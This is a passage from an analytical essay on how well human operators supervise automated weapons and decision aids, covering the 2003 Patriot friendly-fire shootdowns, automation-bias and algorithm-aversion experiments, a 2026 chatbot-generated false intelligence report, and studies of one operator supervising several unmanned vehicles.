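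The gap between being able to act and knowing what to do also exists for weapons operators. A Patriot operator can stop an engagement with a few control actions, so steering times are irrelevant, but the operator still has to understand the situation first. The takeover times measured in drivers should not be applied to weapons operators, because the conditions differ. Drivers can see the road directly, most have years of manual practice, and the test vehicle usually tells them when to take over. A weapons operator sees symbols, rarely handles a real attack and may get no sign that the software is wrong. However, a trained crew expects to intervene, whereas many drivers in these studies were reading or playing a game.

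More time and professional training do not always solve the problem. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says one co-pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which the automation would have blocked in normal flight. All 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues also blame poor design, because a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening.

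An airliner needs someone to fly it when its autopilot is off, but a weapon in automatic mode can fire without its operator. If long monitoring leaves the operator startled and with an outdated understanding of the situation, intervening makes the results worse than the weapon would have produced alone.

### The British Tornado

The first of the two Patriot shootdowns happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 5,500 metres and killed both crew members. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry.

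The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

The software had classified the jet using criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, which were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that its crew could not see. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the jet, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

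According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. Neither source explains how it measured the time, and they may have started counting at different moments. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board had witness statements and the jet's data recorder. On that figure, the crew could have held fire for a while but followed its training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

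This makes the Tornado shootdown weaker evidence for the third premise than it is reputed to be. Bode and Watts say that a lack of vigilance from having too little to do was a key factor in the shootdowns. But the British board did not list inattention or fatigue among its contributory factors, and the crew noticed the track and queried it. The board attributed the crew's lack of situation awareness to missing communications equipment, not to hours of passive watching.

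### Which mode, and how many incidents

Sources disagree about whether a person or the software fired at the Tornado. Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, which they do not specify, the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic" but does not give the mode for either shootdown.

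The British summary does not name the mode either. It says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported this as "autonomous mode", which a reader could mistake for automatic fire. The summary also states that "the Patriot crew launched the missile", and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation likewise found that the crew fired. It is therefore more likely that the crew ordered the launch, though officials might have used the same words about a crew that let an automatic launch go ahead. If the crew did order it, the failure was a wrong approval rather than a late veto.

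Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot. The Defense Science Board counts three because it includes a case in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Patriot was the target in that case, so only the other two are relevant to how well its crews supervised it.

The error rate depends even more on the choice of denominator. Of the 11 engagements American Patriot units carried out, two (18%) hit friendly jets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The 18% figure shows how far a crew could trust a proposed engagement, while the rate per sortie shows the risk to a pilot on a single flight. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with nine ballistic missile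 engagements amid thousands of friendly flights.

### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

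The interceptor used its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. Hawley doubts the crew knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

Central Command published a different account. Its summary said that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report reinforced the others, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not explain how.

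The accounts may partly describe the same events, since an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. But they contradict each other on whether the radar was tracking the jet or a false track. False tracks were a known problem. The television station CBS-11 reported that Patriot units had seen hundreds of them in 2003. Hawley used the Army's investigation reports, but Central Command's summary is the official finding and appeared 12 years before *Patriot Wars*.

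If Hawley's account is right, the second look failed because it applied to the launchers rather than the target. A useful check would have required someone to decide whether this track was a missile before taking the launchers off standby. The director also used "ready" to mean preparation, while in the software it meant permission to fire. The arrangement was safe only if someone at headquarters remembered which mode distant batteries were in, and supervisors tend to lose that kind of awareness.

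The standby order did not necessarily make the result worse than the machine alone would have. With its launchers ready from the start, a battery in automatic mode would presumably have fired at the same false track, perhaps sooner. The order compares less well with semi-automatic mode, in which an operator would have had to order a shot at that track. Commanders had a reason to avoid that mode, since in Hawley's view ballistic missile engagements are too complex and fast for it. Even so, Patriot units had moved away from automatic fire before. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how units in the 1991 Gulf War, where the system also reacted to false targets, switched to a manual mode that let operators decide when to fire.

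The director had one more chance to intervene after the launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile, saying there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight. The director would have had to realise that the order had caused a launch, recognise the track as false and stop the missile, all within its flight time. A Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

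The Army eventually replaced standby, the improvised check, with a setting called Weapon Safe. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls standby a poor solution and explains that under Weapon Safe, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, so they are again making a decision about the target.

### Hawley's case against relying on supervision

Hawley argues that reliable supervision of a complex automated weapon is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". A supervisor has to stay alert while nothing happens, keep a broad picture of the airspace and know the software well enough to recognise when it is wrong. People are poor at the first two, and the Army had not trained its crews for the third. But current automation is not reliable enough to run without people. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" between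 manual control and full, reliable automation, borrowing the phrase from the design researcher Donald Norman.

The argument is somewhat more credible because it came before the accidents. In 1992, Hawley drafted a paper that warned the Army about automatic mode. It was later published in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley makes the more modest claim that the field can predict which kinds of errors will occur, but not when or how often.

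Hawley gives no figures for how often crews correctly stopped a bad shot, which is a serious gap. Without them, showing that supervision sometimes fails does not show that it makes results worse on average. *Patriot Wars* supports highly automated operation against mass missile attacks and otherwise recommends crews with more expertise who know when to distrust the system. Hawley does not conclude that armed forces should remove the operator. The paper is best read as a warning against assuming that the supervisor is a dependable safeguard.

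### Larger crews, rotation, active work and harder training

One response is to organise the crew as the Navy does on Aegis ships, where several sailors help to identify each track. This keeps people in the loop and gives them colleagues who may notice a mistake. The Army borrowed the idea after 2003. Hawley's 2007 report describes a new fire coordination centre for Patriot battalions, similar in concept to an Aegis cruiser's command centre, and growing acceptance that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves.

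The Army tested the centre in 2006 along with new software. Friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had been poorly trained, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-prepared centre could do. Larger crews have also failed at sea, on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*. If Central Command's account of the F/A-18 is correct, adding people reinforced the mistake, because three groups took one another's reports as confirmation.

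Rotation helps operators stay attentive. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. But after each handover, the new operator has to work out the situation from scratch. On the *Gettysburg*, the new shift did not know that the IFF equipment was faulty. Short watches therefore need an overlap in which the outgoing operator explains what is happening, as with the early arrivals Bainbridge described.

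Giving the operator real work addresses both attention and situation awareness. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated system and handed one task back to them for 10 minutes midway through the session. Afterwards they were better at detecting the automation's failures. A Patriot crew could identify some tracks by hand in quiet periods. The crew would have to stop when a raid begins, and manual identification can also introduce errors.

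Breaking Defense reports that an engineer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky proposes a different way for pilots and automation to share work. The automation would always be on, would monitor the pilot as well as the aircraft, and would return tasks only once it detected that the pilot was ready. This could help on a long flight, but it is less useful in air defence, where the software cannot wait for the operator to be ready when a missile is incoming.

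Hawley's preferred remedy is harder training. Before 2003, Patriot crews practised routine drills, and the Army's own board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley wants them to work through difficult and ambiguous cases with expert instructors and detailed feedback. A demonstration with soldiers from an operational unit gave positive results. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that the Army funded for less experienced operators.

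Training can help operators understand the software and how it fails, but it is less likely to keep them alert through an uneventful night. Hawley also warns that the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most are hard to simulate. Some organisations do sustain high performance in demanding conditions, and Hawley lists air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. But their staff mostly do the work themselves, so they are not closely comparable to a crew that watches a machine do it.

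The Army has been slow to adopt the harder training. By 2011 units could get more simulators, but Hawley saw little change in how instructors used them. Operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, and the Army's personnel system usually moved them to other posts before then.

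## Accepting wrong machine advice and rejecting right advice

The argument's fourth premise is that people weigh machine advice badly, accepting some that is wrong and rejecting some that is right. Researchers usually study these mistakes separately. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement.

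Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no prompt (an error of omission). For example, a crew might fire at a friendly jet because the software has labelled it a missile, or overlook a drone because no alert appeared. Complacency, which means checking a machine less than one should, can lead to both errors. It usually arises because the machine has worked well so far and other tasks compete for attention.

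A crew that accepts every proposal or never uses its veto performs exactly as well as the software alone. Automation bias makes such a crew worthless as a safeguard, but it does further harm only if someone was counting on the crew to catch mistakes. If a commander lets a Patriot battery classify tracks as hostile on weak evidence because a person will check them, and that person checks nothing, there will be more wrong engagements than if the commander had planned for no check.

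### Why curing one mistake can worsen the other

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a crew accepts them all. A lecture on the software's failures then makes the crew more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. The crew now rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, so it avoids 30 mistakes and makes 190 new ones.

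A visible failure can have the same effect as the lecture. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people watch an algorithm make forecasts, then choose between betting on it and betting on a human forecaster. People who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. A crew whose weapon has just hit a friendly aircraft may therefore resist the software in the next raid, even when most of its proposals are right.

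To reduce both mistakes, operators must be better able to tell when the machine is right and when it is wrong. A crew that knows that its software confuses descending jets with missiles, but rarely misjudges large, slow aircraft, can question a missile label on a descending target and accept the label on a large, slow one.

### Targeting aids and imperfect automation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both forms of automation bias in a simple flight simulation. Some participants had an aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, and everyone had instruments that were always correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, the people using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without the aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases, although the instruments contradicted it. The participants were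 students, but experience does not reliably prevent these errors. In a related simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire.

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, applied this research to military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). A targeting aid might recommend which missile to send against a mobile launcher that will drive away in minutes. Cummings argued that people who receive a computed solution tend to stop looking for evidence against it, and that urgency can make this worse. Cummings therefore advised against high levels of automation in time-critical command decisions unless the aid is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is. The evidence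 came largely from aviation. In an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), a flight-planning tool that automatically proposed a route influenced users' choices even when the route was poor.

This advice works better for the mobile launcher than for an incoming missile. A planner with ten minutes can compare several options, but a crew with 20 seconds may not have time for the extra work that less automation would require.

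Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested a targeting aid in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants matched friendly units with enemy targets. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information, and three others ranked or recommended pairings to different degrees. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

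People worked faster with correct advice than by hand. When the 80% aid was wrong, people who received recommendations lost more accuracy than people who received only organised information. With the 60% aid, errors hurt performance in every version. The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data. That conclusion concerns cases where the aid fails, and an aid that recommends a shot could still give better results overall if it is right often enough. Users could also spend the time it saves on checking.

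### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked who is most likely to rely on AI too much. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Sweden. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave a first answer and then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice:

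- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it
- whether the identification was right or wrong

In a ninth, control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as people knew more about it, and the results supported this. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this excess levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's testing also affected reliance.

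For armed forces, the pattern implies that a short introduction to AI could be worse than none. But the top end of the curve provides little evidence about real experts, because the measure of background combined knowledge with experience and familiarity, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the comparison group, which is about what guessing would achieve.

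The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where all three features were at least partly visible and a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). By the paper's count, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

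These percentages depend heavily on which trials are counted in the denominator. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, so about half of them had no wrong advice to follow. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are roughly double the original percentages, but cadets still follow wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

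The figures for rejected right advice have a more serious problem. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so people whose first answer already agreed with the right advice seem to count as having rejected it. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had right advice, 229 of about 258 count as rejections. For all of these to be real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89% of the trials with right advice, which is implausible given their practice scores.

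The estimates in the table assume that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as practice answers.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all easier AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after a right first answer (estimate) | About 10% | About 35% |
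| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all easier AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Rejected right advice after a wrong first answer (estimate) | About 50% | About 80% |

These estimates are rough. If the time limit and obscured pictures cut the accuracy of the cadets' first answers to 70%, the cadets rejected about 63% of the right corrections instead of 50%. But they may well have handled both right and wrong advice better than the public did, and the published aversion figures would not show this. On the same assumptions, AI advice led the cadets to correct about 29 wrong answers and change about 20 right answers to wrong ones, while it led the public to correct about 78 and get about 143 wrong that had been right.

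Refusing this advice was also probably not a mistake. A cadet who is right 77% of the time would usually do better to ignore an adviser that is right half the time. Participants who read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing could reasonably have expected it to be more accurate, though.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The matched public barely reacted to either the testing or the type of adviser. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But advisers in the experiment were equally accurate under both testing descriptions, so the cadets were reacting to a label unrelated to whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to tested advisers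 would help them with a real weapon only if its tests resembled the conditions of the war.

The paper attributes the difference between the cadets and the public to the cadets' military and AI education, but acknowledges that it cannot prove the cause. Other differences could have contributed. The public answered in 2022, and the cadets answered three years later for a small course bonus. People who are close to guessing also have more reason to take advice. In the statistical model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the claim that AI education protected the cadets, although a linear model could miss a curved relationship like the one in the earlier survey.

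A 12-minute survey without danger cannot show how a crew would treat advice while a missile approaches. It also cannot show how people behave when the machine is almost always right, because the machine in this survey was wrong half the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that they could not test errors of omission, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. This gap matters most for an operator with a veto, who has to notice a bad shot that the software presents as routine.

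### Serving personnel, and following orders

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. McGuire and Bernkopf's earlier experiment, with mostly active-duty participants, is better evidence of calibration in one respect, because its AI partners actually differed in accuracy. Neither experiment measures how often a trained air defence crew accepts a wrong label or rejects a right one.

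Research on military attitudes is more common. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, which asked people to judge hypothetical systems with varying features. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin summarise this line of work as finding that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about its appropriate use and oversight. Officers' stated preferences may not predict well what they do at a console.

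Policy can also lead people to accept wrong advice. If standing procedures tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin blame the organisation. They take a similar view of Lavender, judging that early reports of reviewers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. The officers who spoke to +972 gave a different account of the review times. But if commanders did knowingly accept a 10% error rate, training reviewers to resist automation bias would change little. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had also learned to trust the system, and retraining a crew like that means changing what the army teaches as well as how individuals think.

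The paper's example of aversion in combat rests on the mistaken claim that Aegis had identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner.

### Why better aids can let more errors through

People check a machine less when it rarely fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. People whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so participants missed failures mainly because they were busy with the other tasks.

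Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that more accurate aids make automation bias more likely. But the finding they quote only compares aids that were constantly accurate with aids whose accuracy varied. Consistency could explain part of the effect, because people using a consistent aid get no reminder that it can be wrong.

Checking less often is partly sensible, because each check takes time and finds fewer mistakes as the machine improves. It becomes a problem if people reduce their checking faster than the machine improves. Suppose software misidentifies 100 of 1,000 tracks and the crew catches 70 of these mistakes, so 30 get through. An upgrade reduces the misidentifications to 40, but the crew now trusts the software more and catches only 8, so 32 get through, two more than before the upgrade.

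This effect has a limit. Once the software makes fewer than 30 mistakes per 1,000 tracks, fewer get through than before the upgrade, even if the crew catches none. When a weapon is very reliable, the decline in checking therefore justifies no longer relying on the crew to catch mistakes, but not choosing a worse weapon.

Organisations can keep people checking by showing them errors on purpose. Airport X-ray machines add fake images of weapons to scans of real luggage so that screeners keep looking. Adding fake software errors to a live air defence display would be dangerous, so crews would have to encounter them in a simulator. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced an aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

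### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive, though they are often the first remedy designers suggest. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did reduce overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than working it out from scratch.

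A weapons crew can't check a label like "hostile, 94% match" without knowing the reason for it. If the label is "hostile because it has not answered IFF," the crew knows to ask whether the IFF equipment is working, but this helps only if someone can find out before the deadline.

Displays can also force people to think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some participants decide first or wait for the AI's recommendation. These methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. A reviewer of planned strikes could easily record a judgement before seeing the software's. On a ship under attack, the extra step would take seconds that the crew may need to make the decision.

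Confidence displays have a better record in time-critical work. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested pilots in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not make the final decisions more accurate, partly because people had little knowledge to add when the AI's confidence was low.

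A confidence figure is useful only if it drops when the machine is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of failing IFF equipment, software that had not detected the fault would still display a 98% chance that a silent aircraft was hostile, when the true figure was 71%. A crew that trusted the display would be more confident than if the display had shown no figure.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

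Newer decision-support systems include chatbots, which can state a guess as fluently as a fact. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The article also reports a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default answers made users more confident but no closer to the truth.

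In September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military then prepared to intercept the ship.

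*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. By the time officials halted the operation, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch responded to CNN's questions.

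The analyst accepted a chatbot's answer without noticing that it was wrong, which is an error of commission. The commanders received what looked like an ordinary report and, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, treated it as accurate. If they did not know that AI had produced it, their mistake was to trust a colleague's work, and training on automation bias would not have prevented that. A note in the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted an earlier check.

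Officials examined the report more closely before the boarding and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. None of the accounts explains what prompted them to look. They had the underlying intelligence to compare with the report, and preparing a boarding gave them time to do it. A crew defending a ship from a missile may lack both the information and the time for such a check.

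The episode is evidence both for and against human review. One person turned a machine's mistake into an official report, and others stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. It is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because the chatbot did not select a target or control a weapon. Schuler and The Maritime Executive both rely on CNN, so their articles do not independently confirm what its anonymous sources said.

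CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them. Days later, three US senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). An inquiry could establish how many false reports analysts and commanders had caught and how many they had acted on, which a single near miss cannot show.

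## Intervening too often when supervising many machines

The argument's fifth premise is that needless interventions take time from other decisions and sometimes disrupt work that was going well. Most tests of this premise use simulations in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles, because an operator with one weapon and one target has few other decisions to neglect.

### How often to re-plan

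Cummings, the former fighter pilot who warned about targeting aids, ran several such experiments at MIT. One person supervised two surveillance drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. They divided the tasks among themselves and chose their own routes. The operator identified targets, could send vehicles to search particular areas and had to approve every weapon launch.

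Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid re-planning could overload operators and lower the performance of the whole system. In their study, the software could produce a new schedule about every ten seconds, but the researchers held most of these back. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a green light and a sound told the operator that a better schedule was ready. With or without a prompt, the operator could open a comparison screen and accept the schedule, reject it or try to change it. This screen replaced the map, so an operator studying schedules could not watch the vehicles.

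Only nine of the 31 participants kept to the timing of the prompts. These nine, whom the researchers called consenters, performed better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts some or most of the time. The consenters changed about 30% of the schedules the software proposed, so they were not simply obeying it.

Participants sorted themselves into the groups, so this comparison does not prove that keeping to the prompts improves performance. The consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants who had served tended to have negative attitudes to unmanned vehicles. Some of the extra re-planning may also have been a reasonable response to poor software. The planner frustrated about 35% of participants, one of whom complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do" (Clare, 2010, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned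 Vehicle Scheduling*).

In a later experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people had a dial that set the time between prompts. They used it in 62% of sessions but tended to stay near the starting value. People found the fewest targets and did the least tracking in sessions that started with a prompt every 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that started at 45 seconds. They re-planned about equally often whatever the starting value, so more frequent re-planning cannot easily explain the poor results of the 30-second start. The interruptions themselves may have caused them.

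The effect of frequent intervention also depends on the measure of performance. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that with more re-planning, the vehicles destroyed more targets but were worse at tracking targets.

### When changing the plan helped

Some interventions in these experiments were clearly worth making. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues compared the nine consenters with a person who accepted every schedule and never added a search task. The consenters found between 20% and 50% more targets at every prompting rate. They also searched up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when prompts came every 120 seconds.

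The software planned its search routes only four waypoints ahead, so it could miss promising areas further away. The operators could see those areas on the map and send vehicles to them. Their changes made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets destroyed. Once an operator had marked a target as hostile, the software only had to keep the armed drone in position until the operator approved the launch, and it did this well without help.

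The result is evidence against a general rule of leaving the software alone, but it comes from only the best nine of 31 participants. An average operator might have gained less than the consenters did, or done worse than the person who accepted everything.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Each vehicle that an operator adds leaves less time for the others. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, start from a formula that robotics researchers use to estimate the limit:

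number of vehicles = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can operate unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the formula gives 60/20 + 1, or four drones. The operator attends to the other three while the first operates unattended.

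This operator would be busy all the time. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators should spend no more than 70% of their time on interaction. Each drone in the example takes 20 seconds out of every 80, or 25%, so that limit allows only two drones.

The formula also assumes that each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, drones wait while the operator is busy or has not noticed that they need attention. Mitchell and colleagues add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 20 seconds on average, the result falls to 60/40 + 1, or 2.5, which again means two drones.

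Queues matter most when requests have deadlines. Suppose four armed drones each find a target at the same moment, each shot needs an answer within 50 seconds, and each review takes 20 seconds.

| Drone | Review starts (seconds) | Review ends (seconds) | Answer in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 60 | No |
| D | 60 | 80 | No |

C and D lose their shots if the drones need approval to fire, and fire without a completed review if the operator has only a veto. Suppose the operator first spends 20 seconds slightly improving another vehicle's route. The review of A then ends at 40 seconds, which is still in time, but the review of B ends at 60, which is now too late. Tracks on an air defence display can queue in the same way.

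Designers can raise the number of vehicles one person can supervise by building vehicles that need attention less often. Cutting the review time to 10 seconds also raises the formula's result from four drones to seven, but the formula doesn't account for how many wrong targets a 10-second review would catch. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, summarise earlier studies in which people tracked targets better with two vehicles but found three or more difficult to manage.

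### Automation that invites intervention

Mitchell and colleagues tested how different kinds of software affect these queues. Twelve people each supervised four armed drones that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule while their orders changed. Three people used each of four designs, which ranged from a written schedule to software that acted unless the operator vetoed it.

The worst results came from a design meant to prevent overload. It predicted when the operator would be too busy and suggested ways to spread out the work. Operators tried to perfect the schedules of all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and the extra work overwhelmed them. They also asked for more changes to target deadlines than operators using the other designs. Only three people used each design, so a few individuals could have had a large effect on the results. Still, the outcome suggests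 that showing operators more of the future can give them more to adjust.

Some operators intervene even when they agree with the machine. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which software announced each action and carried it out unless the operator objected. Operators consistently performed the announced action by hand before the software could, so the veto arrangement saved them little effort. In a follow-up, shorter veto periods raised workload and worsened performance.

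*The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) reports an experiment in which students each managed four simulated drones. Software that was right 80% of the time recommended answers in two surveillance tasks. Lin varied the level of automation by requiring some participants to approve each recommendation and giving others 20 or 30 seconds to veto it. Lin also varied the number of other jobs participants had to do, which arrived at a rate of either 6 or 14 a minute.

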